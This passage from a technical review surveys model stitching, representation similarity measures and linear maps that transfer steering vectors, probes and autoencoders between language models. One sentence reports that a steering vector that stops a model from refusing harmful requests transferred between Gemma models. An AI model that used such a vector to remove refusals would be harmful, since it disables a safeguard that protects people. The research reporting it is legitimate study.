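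*ReStNet* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses CKA to choose where to stitch two networks, so that the result fits on small devices with different amounts of memory. The method computes CKA for every pair of layers across the two networks and stitches at the pair with the highest score. If the stitched network has too many parameters, the method tries the pair with the next-highest score. The larger network supplies the early layers, the reverse of KLAS, and only the stitching layer is trained. Wang and colleagues tested convolutional networks, transformers and mixtures of the two on five image datasets, and report that the method offers a flexible trade-off between accuracy and resource use with little training. Stitching at pairs with high CKA can therefore work well, but these experiments don't test how closely accuracy follows CKA from pair to pair.

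This is compatible with the low correlation for CKA in the KLAS experiments. A method that searches every pair of layers mainly has to avoid very bad matches, such as an early layer joined to a late one, and CKA is good at distinguishing layers at different depths. KLAS stitches only between blocks in the same stage of Swin, which already excludes many of the worst matches, so the score has to separate pairs that are all fairly reasonable.

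### Tests against linear probes

Training thousands of stitching layers takes a lot of compute, so other researchers have checked similarity scores against the accuracy of a linear probe, which takes less. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt take the representation with the highest probe accuracy in a set as the reference. For every other representation, they compute its distance from the reference and the difference in probe accuracy. A good measure should rank the representations in the same order as the accuracy differences do, which they test with a rank correlation.

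A preliminary test deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the weakest. For each measure, it recorded how many had to be deleted before the distance between the original and reduced layers exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random starts. For CKA this took 97% of the components, by which point a probe that classified the sentiment of sentences had fallen from 80% accuracy to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. For Procrustes distance it took about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and for PWCCA about 55%, with accuracy at 75%.

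PWCCA had the opposite weakness, because random initialization affected it more than a large change in depth. Under PWCCA, the seventh layer of one BERT model was less similar to the seventh layer of another than to any other layer of its own model.

The full tests give Spearman correlations for several collections of networks. In some of them, the similarity scores are computed only on ordinary inputs, but the outcome is the whole network's accuracy on unusual inputs.

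| What varies in the collection | Outcome | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth and random start, BERT | probe, sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and random start, BERT | probe, sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning, BERT | accuracy on sentences that defeat word-matching | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Random seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning, BERT | accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
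| Random seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning, BERT | accuracy on numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Random start, ResNet-14 | accuracy on corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | not computed |

Ding and colleagues recommended Procrustes distance because it was near the top in most tests, while CKA and PWCCA each did well in some and poorly in others. The differences between rows are much larger than those between measures. On BERT, all three measures did well when the collection included different depths and worse when the models differed only in their random seeds.

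The 2021 networks were small. Balogh and Jelasity later repeated the procedure on ResNet-18s and small vision transformers trained on the image datasets CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. Their sensitivity test deletes components from a layer, and their specificity test compares all layers of networks with different random starts. They added direct matching, which they scored by its regression error and by the relative accuracy of the stitched network. The table gives the lowest and highest Spearman correlation across the six combinations of network and dataset.

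| Measure | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| Linear CKA | 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| PWCCA | 0.78 to 0.95 | 0.42 to 0.91 |
| Direct matching, regression error | 0.75 to 0.91 | about 0 to 0.98 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.72 to 0.86 | about 0 to 0.99 |

The accuracy of direct matching was the most consistent measure. Its correlation never fell below 0.86, though it did not always rank first. Procrustes distance had no significant correlation in one of the specificity tests, so Balogh and Jelasity reject the earlier recommendation. For four of the five measures, their specificity results for the CIFAR-10 transformers match their sensitivity results for one layer of the SVHN ResNets to four decimal places, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

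Regression error did well on the smaller ResNets, but its correlation was about zero on the ImageNet ones. Balogh and Jelasity define it as the raw size of the error, without dividing by the variance as R² does. A layer can therefore score worse just because its activations are larger, which may explain some of the failures. In the ImageNet test, the accuracy of the same fitted map still had a correlation of 0.96. Running the map's output through the receiver's later layers evidently provided information that the size of the error did not.

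Part of the difference between measures could come from how the data were prepared. For CKA, Balogh and Jelasity treated each image as one sample, with the activations from all its grid positions in a single row. For PWCCA and Procrustes distance, they treated every grid position as a separate sample. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark that applies six tests to 24 similarity measures on networks for images, language and graphs, mentions the effect of such preprocessing but does not explore it. The benchmark is intended partly as a guide to which measure suits which kind of network or use, so it does not assume that one measure is best everywhere. Balogh and Jelasity also cite a 2024 study by Hayne, Jung and Carter, *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, as evidence that similarity measures often fail such tests.

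A probe test gives only indirect evidence about stitching. Probe accuracy is measured on one representation at a time, so two representations can have equal probe accuracy and still contain different information about the input. Probing also leaves out the receiver's later layers. The results should carry over fairly well to a stitch just before the last layer, which is close to a linear probe of the source, but less well to a stitch in the middle of a network.

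### Why the correlations differ

Correlations for CKA run from about 0 to 0.99 in these studies. Much of that spread comes from the collections of pairs. A correlation depends on how much the pairs differ, as well as on how closely the outcome follows the score. Suppose the outcome rises in a straight line with similarity, with the same amount of scatter everywhere, and the correlation over a wide collection is r. In a narrower collection, where the spread of similarity scores is only a fraction k of the original, the correlation is

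r′ = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

With r = 0.9 and k = 0.2, r′ is 0.38. The measure is the same, but the differences in similarity are now small compared with the scatter. This fits Ding and colleagues' results for BERT. Their correlations were high for collections that included every depth and lower, between 0.03 and 0.57, for models that differed only in their seeds.

The same effect is a reason to doubt the high values. Layers at similar depths tend to have similar representations and similar probe accuracy, so any measure that tracks depth will do well when the layers compared span a whole network. Sanyal and colleagues found that KL divergence, too, was generally lowest between blocks at similar depths. To be useful for choosing a stitch, a score must improve on matching layers by position. SN-Net's rule beat both CKA and direct matching on Swin, and Γ improved on the rule only slightly when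 the networks were fixed. The correlation studies do not report how much any score adds once depth is known.

A narrow range cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Sanyal and colleagues evaluated CKA and Γ in the same experiment and got correlations of 0.28 and 0.84, respectively. Γ compares class predictions, and the experiment measured accuracy on those same classes. CKA mostly reflects high-variance directions, whether or not they help distinguish the classes. Scores that use the task therefore have an advantage here, but they lose it if the task changes. Someone reusing a Swin stitch for another task would have to train new probes, while the old CKA scores would still apply to the same images.

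The choice of outcome measure also matters. Relative accuracy divides by the receiver's performance, so a high value is easier to reach when the receiver is weak. In Rai and Ganguly's work on particle jets, a stitched network that took its first five blocks from ParT had almost twice the background rejection of the receiver, Lund-ParT, but only 91% of what ParT achieves alone. The CKA between the two representations is the same whichever network is used as the baseline. In a grid like Almudévar and Ortega's, which mixes networks of different quality, some of the high relative accuracies at low similarity may come from weak receivers.

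An easy test set has a similar effect. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two networks can appear functionally alike because the inputs are easy to classify, and that unusual inputs tend to reveal their differences. If nearly every stitch scores above 0.95, there is little variation for a similarity score to predict.

For someone with labelled images and both networks, direct-matching accuracy has a practical advantage over all the other scores because it measures the performance of an actual stitched network, and fitting the map takes one matrix calculation. A good result is already a working stitch, and task-loss matching can start from the same map. A poor result is less informative, because Csiszárik and colleagues found layers where direct matching failed and task-loss matching succeeded. Sanyal and colleagues could have compared this score with Γ on the same stitches in KLAS, but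 they ranked direct matches by regression error without first running them through the receiver.

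## How small matching errors grow through the later layers

Regression error measures the mismatch at the point where the networks are stitched together, but not how the receiver's frozen layers then change it. The Lipschitz bound limits the mismatch's growth with one worst-case constant, but an actual error can grow much less than that, or even shrink.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depth can matter. Suppose the stitching layer's output is off by 0.001 and every later layer makes the error 1.5 times larger. After 2 layers the error is 0.001 × 1.5² ≈ 0.002, and after 20 layers it is 0.001 × 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3.3. If every layer instead reduced the error by a tenth, the error would be about 0.0001 after 20 layers. The regression error at the stitching layer is 0.001 in all three cases.

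Real layers stretch some directions and shrink others. For a small error e, each later layer acts approximately like a matrix J, its Jacobian, which lists how much each output changes per unit of change in each input. After m layers the error is

Jₘ … J₂J₁e

An unrestricted affine map fits each receiver neuron with its own set of weights, so it can minimise errors in harmful directions without accepting larger errors in harmless ones. If the product of the Jacobians were the same matrix J for every input, the final squared error would be ‖(AM − B)Jᵀ‖², and the least-squares map M = A⁺B would minimise it for any J. Training the stitching layer on later activations can therefore improve on a well-fitted affine map only if J varies between inputs or the map is restricted, for example to a low rank or to the same weights at every grid position or token.

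J does vary, because the layers are nonlinear. A common nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Guijt, Thierens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* that this removes differences among negative values. The table shows a made-up example with one source neuron, one receiver neuron and three inputs.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Squared error before ReLU | Squared error after ReLU |
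| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receiver's own value | −5 | 0 | 1 | | |
| Least-squares fit from the source | −4.33 | −1.33 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 0.44 |
| Source's value, copied unchanged | −1 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 0 |

Copying the source gives six times the regression error of the least-squares fit (an R² of 0.23 instead of 0.87), but it matches the target exactly after the ReLU.

### Measurements of error growth

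While studying how to speed up image transformers, Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026, *Later Is Better*) measured how errors spread through DeiT-S, which has 12 layers. They added random noise to each image patch's token after a chosen layer, scaled to a tenth of the token's norm, and measured the relative change in the representation passed to the classifier. Noise added after one of the first four layers changed that representation by 6.0% on average, compared with 2.5% for the last four. When the input images were corrupted with Gaussian noise, the figures were 9.2% and 2.0%.

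So early errors have larger effects, but in none of these averages did the error grow relative to the activations, since 10% noise always produced a change of less than 10%. Part of the difference between early and late layers comes from the design, because the classifier reads a separate class token and noise added to the patches after the last layer therefore has no effect. With that layer left out, the late average on clean images would be about 3.3%.

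Random noise is probably a mild test, because it points in a different direction at every token and much of it can cancel out. A stitching layer instead applies the same imperfect map to every token. Cha and colleagues also tried a more systematic disturbance, removing 16 tokens at a single layer. Across five ways of choosing the tokens and four kinds of image corruption, removing tokens in the first four layers changed the output 6.6 to 38.2 times as much as removing them in the last four.

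Stitching could also produce the larger changes seen on corrupted images, because a stitched network may give the later layers out-of-distribution activations. Cha and colleagues note that standard self-attention, the operation by which a transformer's tokens exchange information, has no finite Lipschitz constant. For a transformer, the Lipschitz bound therefore puts no finite limit on how much an error can grow, unless one limits the range of the activations.

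*Chaos in reason* (2026) followed small disturbances to one token through language models and found that they grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last layers. Their size was almost exactly proportional to that of the initial disturbance, except when the initial disturbance was so small that rounding in 16-bit arithmetic dominated. Halving a small error at the joint should therefore roughly halve its effect in later layers, provided that its direction stays the same.

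How much an error grows can depend on its direction as well as its size. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared disturbances that rotated a language model's activation vectors with disturbances that only changed their length. Both began at a size of 5.0, but by the final layer the rotations had grown to 123.8 (24.8 times the original) and the changes in length to 38.9 (7.8 times). The paper's explanation is that layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, absorbs part of a change in length, while a rotation alters which tokens attend to each other. Regression error is the same for both kinds of disturbance when they are the same size. The sizes reported here are absolute, and activations often get larger with depth too, so growth of 24.8 times is compatible with the relative shrinkage in DeiT-S.

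### Matching the final features

Mai and colleagues studied these effects by stitching together large vision models trained on different data and for different purposes. DINOv2 was trained on about 142 million unlabeled images, and SigLIP 2 was trained on images paired with text. Both have 24 layers. By default, the stitching layer was a small nonlinear network, with two linear layers and a ReLU between them, that processed each token separately.

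With SigLIP 2 as the source and DINOv2 as the receiver, direct matching left a distance on the order of 10⁻³ between the stitching layer's output and DINOv2's own activations. The final features, output by the last transformer layer, differed much more, especially when the models were joined at an early layer. Mai and colleagues suggest that the frozen layers accumulate and possibly amplify the small mismatch.

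The two distances alone can't prove amplification, because they are absolute and the activations may have different sizes at the two layers. A comparison between training methods avoids this problem. In final-feature matching, Mai and colleagues trained the stitching layer to minimise

‖g(T(a)) − g(b)‖²

averaged over images, where a and b are the source's and receiver's activations at the joint and g is the receiver's remaining transformer layers. The resulting stitching layers were about as close to the receiver at the joint as those from direct matching, but much closer at the final features when the joint was early. The receiver and the layers compared were the same, so differences of scale cannot explain the result. What differed was the kind of error, and the distance at the joint barely registered it.

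The accuracy test used fMoW, a set of satellite images in 62 categories such as airfields and hospitals. In every case, Mai and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the final features. The table lists accuracies for stitches after layer 2.

| Training of the stitching layer | DINOv2 → SigLIP 2 | SigLIP 2 → DINOv2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task loss alone | 25.1% | 38.7% |
| Direct matching | 49.4% | 29.9% |
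| Direct matching, then task loss | 33.1% | 35.8% |
| Final-feature matching | 51.4% | 46.4% |
| Final-feature matching, then task loss | 51.7% | 53.8% |
| Intact receiver with a linear classifier | 53.5% | 46.7% |

Final-feature matching without labels almost restored the receiver's accuracy in both directions. It beat direct matching by 16.5 percentage points when DINOv2 was the receiver, but by only 2.0 when SigLIP 2 was. These accuracies may understate the damage to the final features, because the new classifier can adapt to features that have changed but still distinguish the categories. An application that needs the receiver's original features, such as a language model trained on them, would not adapt in this way.

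A joint's distance from the output is evidently not enough to predict how much harm a matching error will do. If errors simply grew with every layer, the advantage of final-feature matching should shrink as the joint moves later. With DINOv2 as the receiver, the advantage did shrink, from at least 14.7 points at layers 2, 6 and 10 to at most 5.1 at layers 14, 18 and 22. With SigLIP 2 as the receiver, however, it was 2.0 points at layer 2, 10.4 at layer 18 and 6.5 at layer 22.

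Training on the task loss alone failed at layer 2 for another reason. Mai and colleagues think the training signal guides the stitching layer poorly because it has to pass back through 22 frozen layers. This can't be the whole explanation, because training on the task loss also lowered the accuracy of a directly matched stitch from 49.4% to 33.1%. Overfitting may have contributed, since there were only 14,260 training images.

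Final-feature matching doesn't need training images from the target task. Mai and colleagues also trained stitching layers after layer 22 on 1.1 million general images and then tested them on satellite photographs. Accuracy was 53.8% with SigLIP 2 as the receiver and 50.0% with DINOv2, each within a percentage point of the result from training on satellite images. On butterfly and moth species, training on the general images worked as well or better. Each stitching layer had therefore learned a correspondence between its two models that was not specific to one set of categories.

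### Linear and nonlinear stitching layers

Most of these results come from a nonlinear stitching layer, so they do not directly show whether one model maps linearly into another. Mai and colleagues also tested a linear stitching layer. The table gives fMoW accuracy by the layer after which they joined the models.

| Direction and stitching layer | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
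| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2, linear | 26.1% | 54.3% | 59.5% | 66.5% | 69.1% | 69.6% |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2, two-layer | 51.7% | 55.8% | 59.3% | 68.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2, linear | 50.3% | 56.4% | 60.0% | 65.7% | 69.6% | 71.9% |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2, two-layer | 53.8% | 53.8% | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.4% | 72.2% |

Mai and colleagues elsewhere report 59.8% at layer 6 and 61.1% at layer 10 for the two-layer version from DINOv2 to SigLIP 2, so small gaps there deserve little weight.

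From layer 14 on, the linear layer was within four points of the nonlinear one in both directions. The only large gap, 25.6 points, was at layer 2 from DINOv2 to SigLIP 2. Perhaps no linear map works well there, but the linear layer may also have trained badly, since its 26.1% is close to the 25.1% that the nonlinear layer reached when its training failed.

A two-layer network of sufficient width can reproduce any linear map, because x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so its best possible fit is at least as good as a linear layer's. But the linear layer scored 2.6 points higher in the layer 6 stitch from SigLIP 2 to DINOv2, which shows that training and generalisation also affect these comparisons. Mai and colleagues tried a still more flexible stitch, retraining one whole source layer through small, low-rank changes to its weights. This allowed the stitch to combine information across tokens,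 but it gave the best result in only one of the twelve cases.

### Stitched models that outperform both parents

At layer 22, the stitch from SigLIP 2 to DINOv2 reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 46.7% for a linear classifier on intact DINOv2 and 53.5% for one on intact SigLIP 2. Most of this gain came from adapting the models to satellite images rather than from combining them. In Mai and colleagues' self-stitching control, which stitches each model to itself, DINOv2 reached 69.9% and SigLIP 2 reached 68.9%. Adaptation therefore accounts for 23.2 points of the 25.5-point gain over intact DINOv2. The second model adds the other 2.3 points, or 37 more correct answers on 1,612 test images.

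The evidence is clearer at the layer 14 joint, where the stitched model reached 69.6%, compared with 59.7% for self-stitched DINOv2 and 62.0% for self-stitched SigLIP 2. The source also visibly influences the answers. At layer 22, exactly one of the two self-stitched models was right on 313 images. On 202 of these, the stitch from SigLIP 2 to DINOv2 and self-stitched SigLIP 2 were either both right or both wrong, so the stitch followed its source more often than its receiver. On the butterfly and moth images, stitches in both directions more often followed DINOv2, the stronger model there.

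No measure of similarity to the receiver could predict when a stitched model will outperform it. If the stitching layer reproduced the receiver's activations perfectly, every such measure would give its best score, and the stitched model would perform exactly like the receiver. For the stitched model to do better, the stitching layer has to pass on something that the receiver's own early layers do not provide. That lowers the similarity score, but so does a harmful error, so a lower score could mean either.

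Much can depend on which model is the source. The table illustrates this by comparing CLIP, an older model trained on images and captions, with DINOv2 on fMoW.

| Joined after layer | CLIP, self-stitched | DINOv2, self-stitched | CLIP into DINOv2 | DINOv2 into CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 48.5% | 41.5% | 53.1% | 54.1% |
| 14 | 63.1% | 59.7% | 65.8% | 68.1% |
| 18 | 59.6% | 68.2% | 63.3% | 72.0% |
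| 22 | 60.7% | 69.9% | 64.0% | 71.9% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that CLIP is a weak source because it discards information that the receiver cannot recover. The results support this for layers 18 and 22, where the stitch from CLIP was much less accurate than self-stitched DINOv2. At layers 6 and 14 it was more accurate than both self-stitched models, so the information seems to disappear, or become hard to use, in CLIP's later layers. Those layers work well as receivers. Feeding SigLIP 2 into CLIP at layer 18 gave the highest accuracy of any pair, 73.2%. At layer 22, accuracy differs by 7.9 points between the two directions of stitching CLIP and DINOv2.

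DINOv3, a newer self-supervised model, mostly fitted the general pattern. Feeding it into SigLIP 2 at layer 22 gave 72.4%, more than either self-stitched model, but at layer 6 the same pair reached 45.0%, below the 50.5% of self-stitched SigLIP 2.

### Matching several later layers

Final-feature matching leaves the layers between the joint and the output unconstrained, so a stitched network could reach the right features by an unusual route. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, constrain those layers too. Write bₗ for the receiver's own activations at layer l and b̂ₗ for the stitched network's. Functional latent alignment trains the stitching layer to minimise the average of

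‖b̂ₗ − bₗ‖ / ‖bₗ‖

over inputs and over the layers from the joint to the last one before the classifier. Dividing by ‖bₗ‖ prevents layers with large activations from dominating. Leaving out the classifier's output is meant to stop the stitching layer from exploiting quirks in how the receiver separates the classes.

To make the comparison fair, Athanasiadis and colleagues first improved direct matching by fitting the map on the whole training set and updating the running averages that the receiver's batch-normalisation layers use to rescale activations. They argue that earlier tests handicapped direct matching by fitting the map on only 100 images and leaving the averages unchanged. Some of its poor results in those tests may therefore come from a badly estimated map or mismatched averages rather than from errors growing in the later layers.

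The first test used adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to make a network fail. An ordinary ResNet-18 classified 94.5% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly but no adversarial ones. A ResNet-18 trained to resist such changes classified 85.5% of normal images and 40.7% of adversarial ones correctly. When Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched two ordinary networks together and trained the stitching layer on adversarial examples, task-loss matching produced some resistance that neither network had, but lowered accuracy on normal images. Functional latent alignment and direct matching produced resistance only when at least one of the networks already had it. Functional latent alignment usually gave the more accurate stitches.

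Direct matching did better than functional latent alignment in one important case, when stitches in the deeper layers joined an ordinary source to a resistant receiver and were trained only on adversarial images. Athanasiadis and colleagues suspect that functional latent alignment had detected a real incompatibility in the later layers that direct matching missed. They also computed CKA on the layer before the classifier. CKA was lowest for the stitch that failed, but differences in CKA generally did not indicate how well one network's activations could replace another's.

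In another test, Athanasiadis and colleagues trained the stitching layer on images from only some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then tested the stitched network on all ten. Every method lost accuracy, but functional latent alignment held up best when the source network had been trained on ImageNet. When both networks had been trained on CIFAR-10, it had a clear advantage only if the stitching layer was trained on a single class. With more classes, direct matching and imitation of the receiver's outputs did about as well, while training on the true labels did worse. Matching intermediate activations gives the stitching layer information about the receiver that class labels don't contain.

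Functional latent alignment also reproduced the asymmetry that Hernandez and colleagues found, in which late source layers can be stitched into early receiver layers but not the reverse. The asymmetry gradually increased as Athanasiadis and colleagues added later layers to the objective one by one. They conclude that it is a property of the networks, not a side effect of training the stitching layer on labels. But the clustering explanation remains possible, because a classifier's last features already group images by class, so matching them gives the stitching layer much of the same information as the labels.

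## Linear maps between language models

The stitched networks described so far pass everything the source has computed to the receiver. Language model researchers more often transfer a single direction, such as one that makes a model answer in German, while the receiver still processes the text with its own early layers. Success then depends on how well the map transfers that direction, whereas a similarity score summarises the whole representation.

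A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has its own residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds an update F:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

A vector that someone adds at one layer therefore also reaches the layers after it.

A steering vector is usually the difference between a model's average activations on texts that show some behaviour and on texts that do not. Adding it to the residual stream makes the behaviour more likely. A linear probe reads the stream without changing it, for example to detect whether a sentence is positive. A sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of thousands of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Many features have a recognisable meaning.

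An affine map T(h) = hP + b from source to receiver treats these objects differently. For a steering vector the constant cancels:

T(h₁) − T(h₂) = (h₁ − h₂)P

A probe needs a map in the opposite direction, which takes the receiver's activations back to the source, where the old probe can read them. An autoencoder needs both maps. Success with probes doesn't guarantee success with steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that even within a single model, the direction that best detected a property was not the best one for steering.

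### From small models to large ones

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined small and large models from the same family. They picked a layer in the smaller model and used SVCCA to choose its counterpart in the larger one, but did not test whether a higher SVCCA score predicts better transfer. They fitted affine maps in both directions by direct matching on web text, with a penalty when mapping activations to the other model and back did not recover the originals. The table gives the cross-entropy of next-token predictions.

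| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe this performance as close to the original, which seems generous. The rise from 2.36 to 3.28 means the typical probability of the right token fell by a factor of about 2.5. In five of the six cases, the stitched model was clearly worse than both of the models it was built from.

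Mapping the smaller model's activations into the larger model's space and back raised the loss by less than 1% in all three pairs. This is weak evidence about the larger model, because almost any map into a wider space can be undone. In Gemma, the same map into the larger space raised the loss by 39% when the 9B model ran on the mapped activations.

The maps can also convert a small model's autoencoder into one for the large model, by multiplying its weight matrices by P. Without further training, the converted autoencoders left 39% to 52% of the variance in the larger model's activations unexplained, compared with 11% to 21% for the originals in the smaller models. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because a converted autoencoder can only use as many dimensions as the small model has. The converted autoencoders were more useful as a starting point for training, which for Pythia reached about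 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch. Fitting the maps took only about 1% of the computation of a full training run. The saving requires an already trained autoencoder for the small model, and it disappears for small dictionaries.

Probes transferred fairly well from the 70M Pythia model to the 160M model. On average over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on all of the smaller model's activations did about as well on the larger model as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features also beat random features, except on tasks about programming languages and human languages, where they had to be retrained.

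Chen and colleagues used steering to try to make Gemma answer English prompts in 20 other languages. The table gives the share of responses in the target language for six of the languages, and the average over all 20.

| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
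| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| Average of 20 | 32% | 22% | 54% | 29% |

The models, layers and map were the same for German and Greek, so no similarity score for the pair of layers could have predicted both results. Steering transferred better for languages that are more common in web text. Fitting a map mostly on English does little to make it accurate for the Greek direction. The French result shows that a transferred vector can outperform the receiver's own. Steering towards formatting instructions transferred less well, perhaps because the maps were not fitted on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

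Chen and colleagues also compared how well structural and semantic features in GPT-2 transferred. To separate the two types, they had a language model rewrite sentences to change the meaning but keep the structure. They classed features that were active in every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural, and the rest as semantic. They then correlated each feature's estimated contribution to the next-token prediction before and after transfer. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, whereas semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings.

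### The linear transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer express a shared set of features in different coordinates, so an affine map should convert one model's representations into another's. They fitted maps from layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B to layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B on ten million tokens. They did not measure similarity beforehand, so their study shows only that a map can work.

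They tested 13 sets of multiple-choice questions on topics such as narcissism and openness. For each question, they measured how much the 9B model preferred one answer to the other when steered with its own vector and when steered with one mapped from the 2B model. The mean correlation between the two sets of preferences ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. These figures overstate the transfer, because some questions favour one answer however the model is steered, and because at a steering strength of zero both versions are the same model, so the correlation is 1. A random vector would have been a useful comparison. They tested transfer more directly with a vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. It had much the same effect on the other model, in both directions, though with only 15 responses at each strength.

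Bello and colleagues add the map's constant term to the steering vector, even though it should cancel out. This pushes the receiving model in the same extra direction for every behaviour. They also note that a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues had mixed or negative results with affine maps.

Another part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They fitted a linear map from the 9B model's autoencoder dictionary to the 2B model's, each with 16,384 features, and the remaining error had a norm of about 114. They take this as strong evidence that the two are linearly related. But if every feature vector has length 1, as is standard, the whole dictionary has a norm of √16,384 = 128. The 9B dictionary has 3,584 columns, and fitting that many columns of random noise would leave an error of about

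√(16,384 − 3,584) ≈ 113

The fit may be no better than chance, which would be unsurprising because separately trained autoencoders list their features in arbitrary order. The random matrices Bello and colleagues used for comparison gave much larger errors, but perhaps only because those matrices had larger entries.

Steering vectors can also transfer between model families. *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models* (Agarwal, 2026) mapped them between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that the mapped vectors succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the receiving models' own vectors, a difference that was not statistically significant.

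### Coordinates based on effects

CKA and R² describe activations without regard to how the later layers use them. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, instead describe a layer by how changes to it affect the output. A model scores each word t by comparing its final activation with an output vector uₜ. To find the matching direction at an earlier layer ℓ, they compute

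J = average of Σ ∂h_final(p′) / ∂hₗ(p), summed over positions p′ ≥ p

vₜ = Jᵀuₜ

The average is over many texts and positions p. The matrix J describes how a small change at one token alters the final activations at that token and all later ones. For a small change δ at layer ℓ, the score of word t before the final normalisation changes by about vₜ · δ on average. The vector vₜ is therefore the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce t. Murphy and Brostow call the geometry of these vectors the model's J-space.

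The dot products between the vectors predict the side effects of an intervention. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy", and by more than that of "carburetor". Comparing the dot products of two models therefore compares how the models respond to interventions, at least small ones.

Murphy and Brostow compared 23 language models from five families, using 1,456 words and a version of CKA that corrects for small samples. Average CKA between families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. The output vectors alone scored 0.64, and models with randomised middle layers scored 0.57, so training the layers accounts for part of the agreement.

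They then tested transfer on 56 ordered pairs of models from different families. For each pair, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to steer the receiver towards 300 other words. They compared the rotation with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights and can stretch and shear as well as rotate. The table gives the rank correlation between the side effects of the mapped vector and those of the receiver's own vector.

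| Map | Middle of the network | Late layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation, after rescaling each model's axes | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

A rotation did 92% as well as ridge regression. Rescaling each model by its own variances closed most of the gap, so shearing added little. In the middle layers, the rotation made the target word the top prediction 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for ridge regression. A rotation fitted on activations for single words also transferred personality traits between chat models, with 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors.

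This study measured both similarity and transfer, but did not report whether the pairs with higher CKA transferred better. The averages give little reason to think they did, since CKA was at least as high in late layers as in the middle, while the side effects matched slightly better in the middle.

### How likeness depends on coordinates

Multiplying a neuron's activation by a constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant can change the CKA of the activations without changing the output, as in the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied. J-space changes in the opposite way, because if the activation becomes ten times larger, a given change to it has a tenth of the effect. If one could rescale models freely like this, one could not infer anything definite about their function from the CKA of either the activations or J-space.

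Murphy and Brostow point out that layer normalisation in language models prevents a later linear map from undoing most linear changes to a representation. Suppose we double the first of two neurons. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) keep their directions, so they are the same as before after normalisation, and any linear correction must leave them unchanged. But a linear map that leaves both unchanged leaves every vector unchanged, so it cannot correct (1, 1), which has become (2, 1) and points in a different direction. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling can be undone for every input. These are the changes that linear CKA ignores, so CKA is better defined for language models than for networks without normalisation.

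This fixes the angles within each model, but it does not explain why a rotation should connect two separately trained models. On activations, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, found that a rotation failed badly. Over 20 pairs of models, its average R² was −0.56, compared with 0.34 for ridge regression. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. If both sets of activations are centred and have the same total variance, and the best rotation makes them overlap by a share s, then

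R² = 2s − 1 for the rotation alone

R² = s² if one overall change of scale is also allowed

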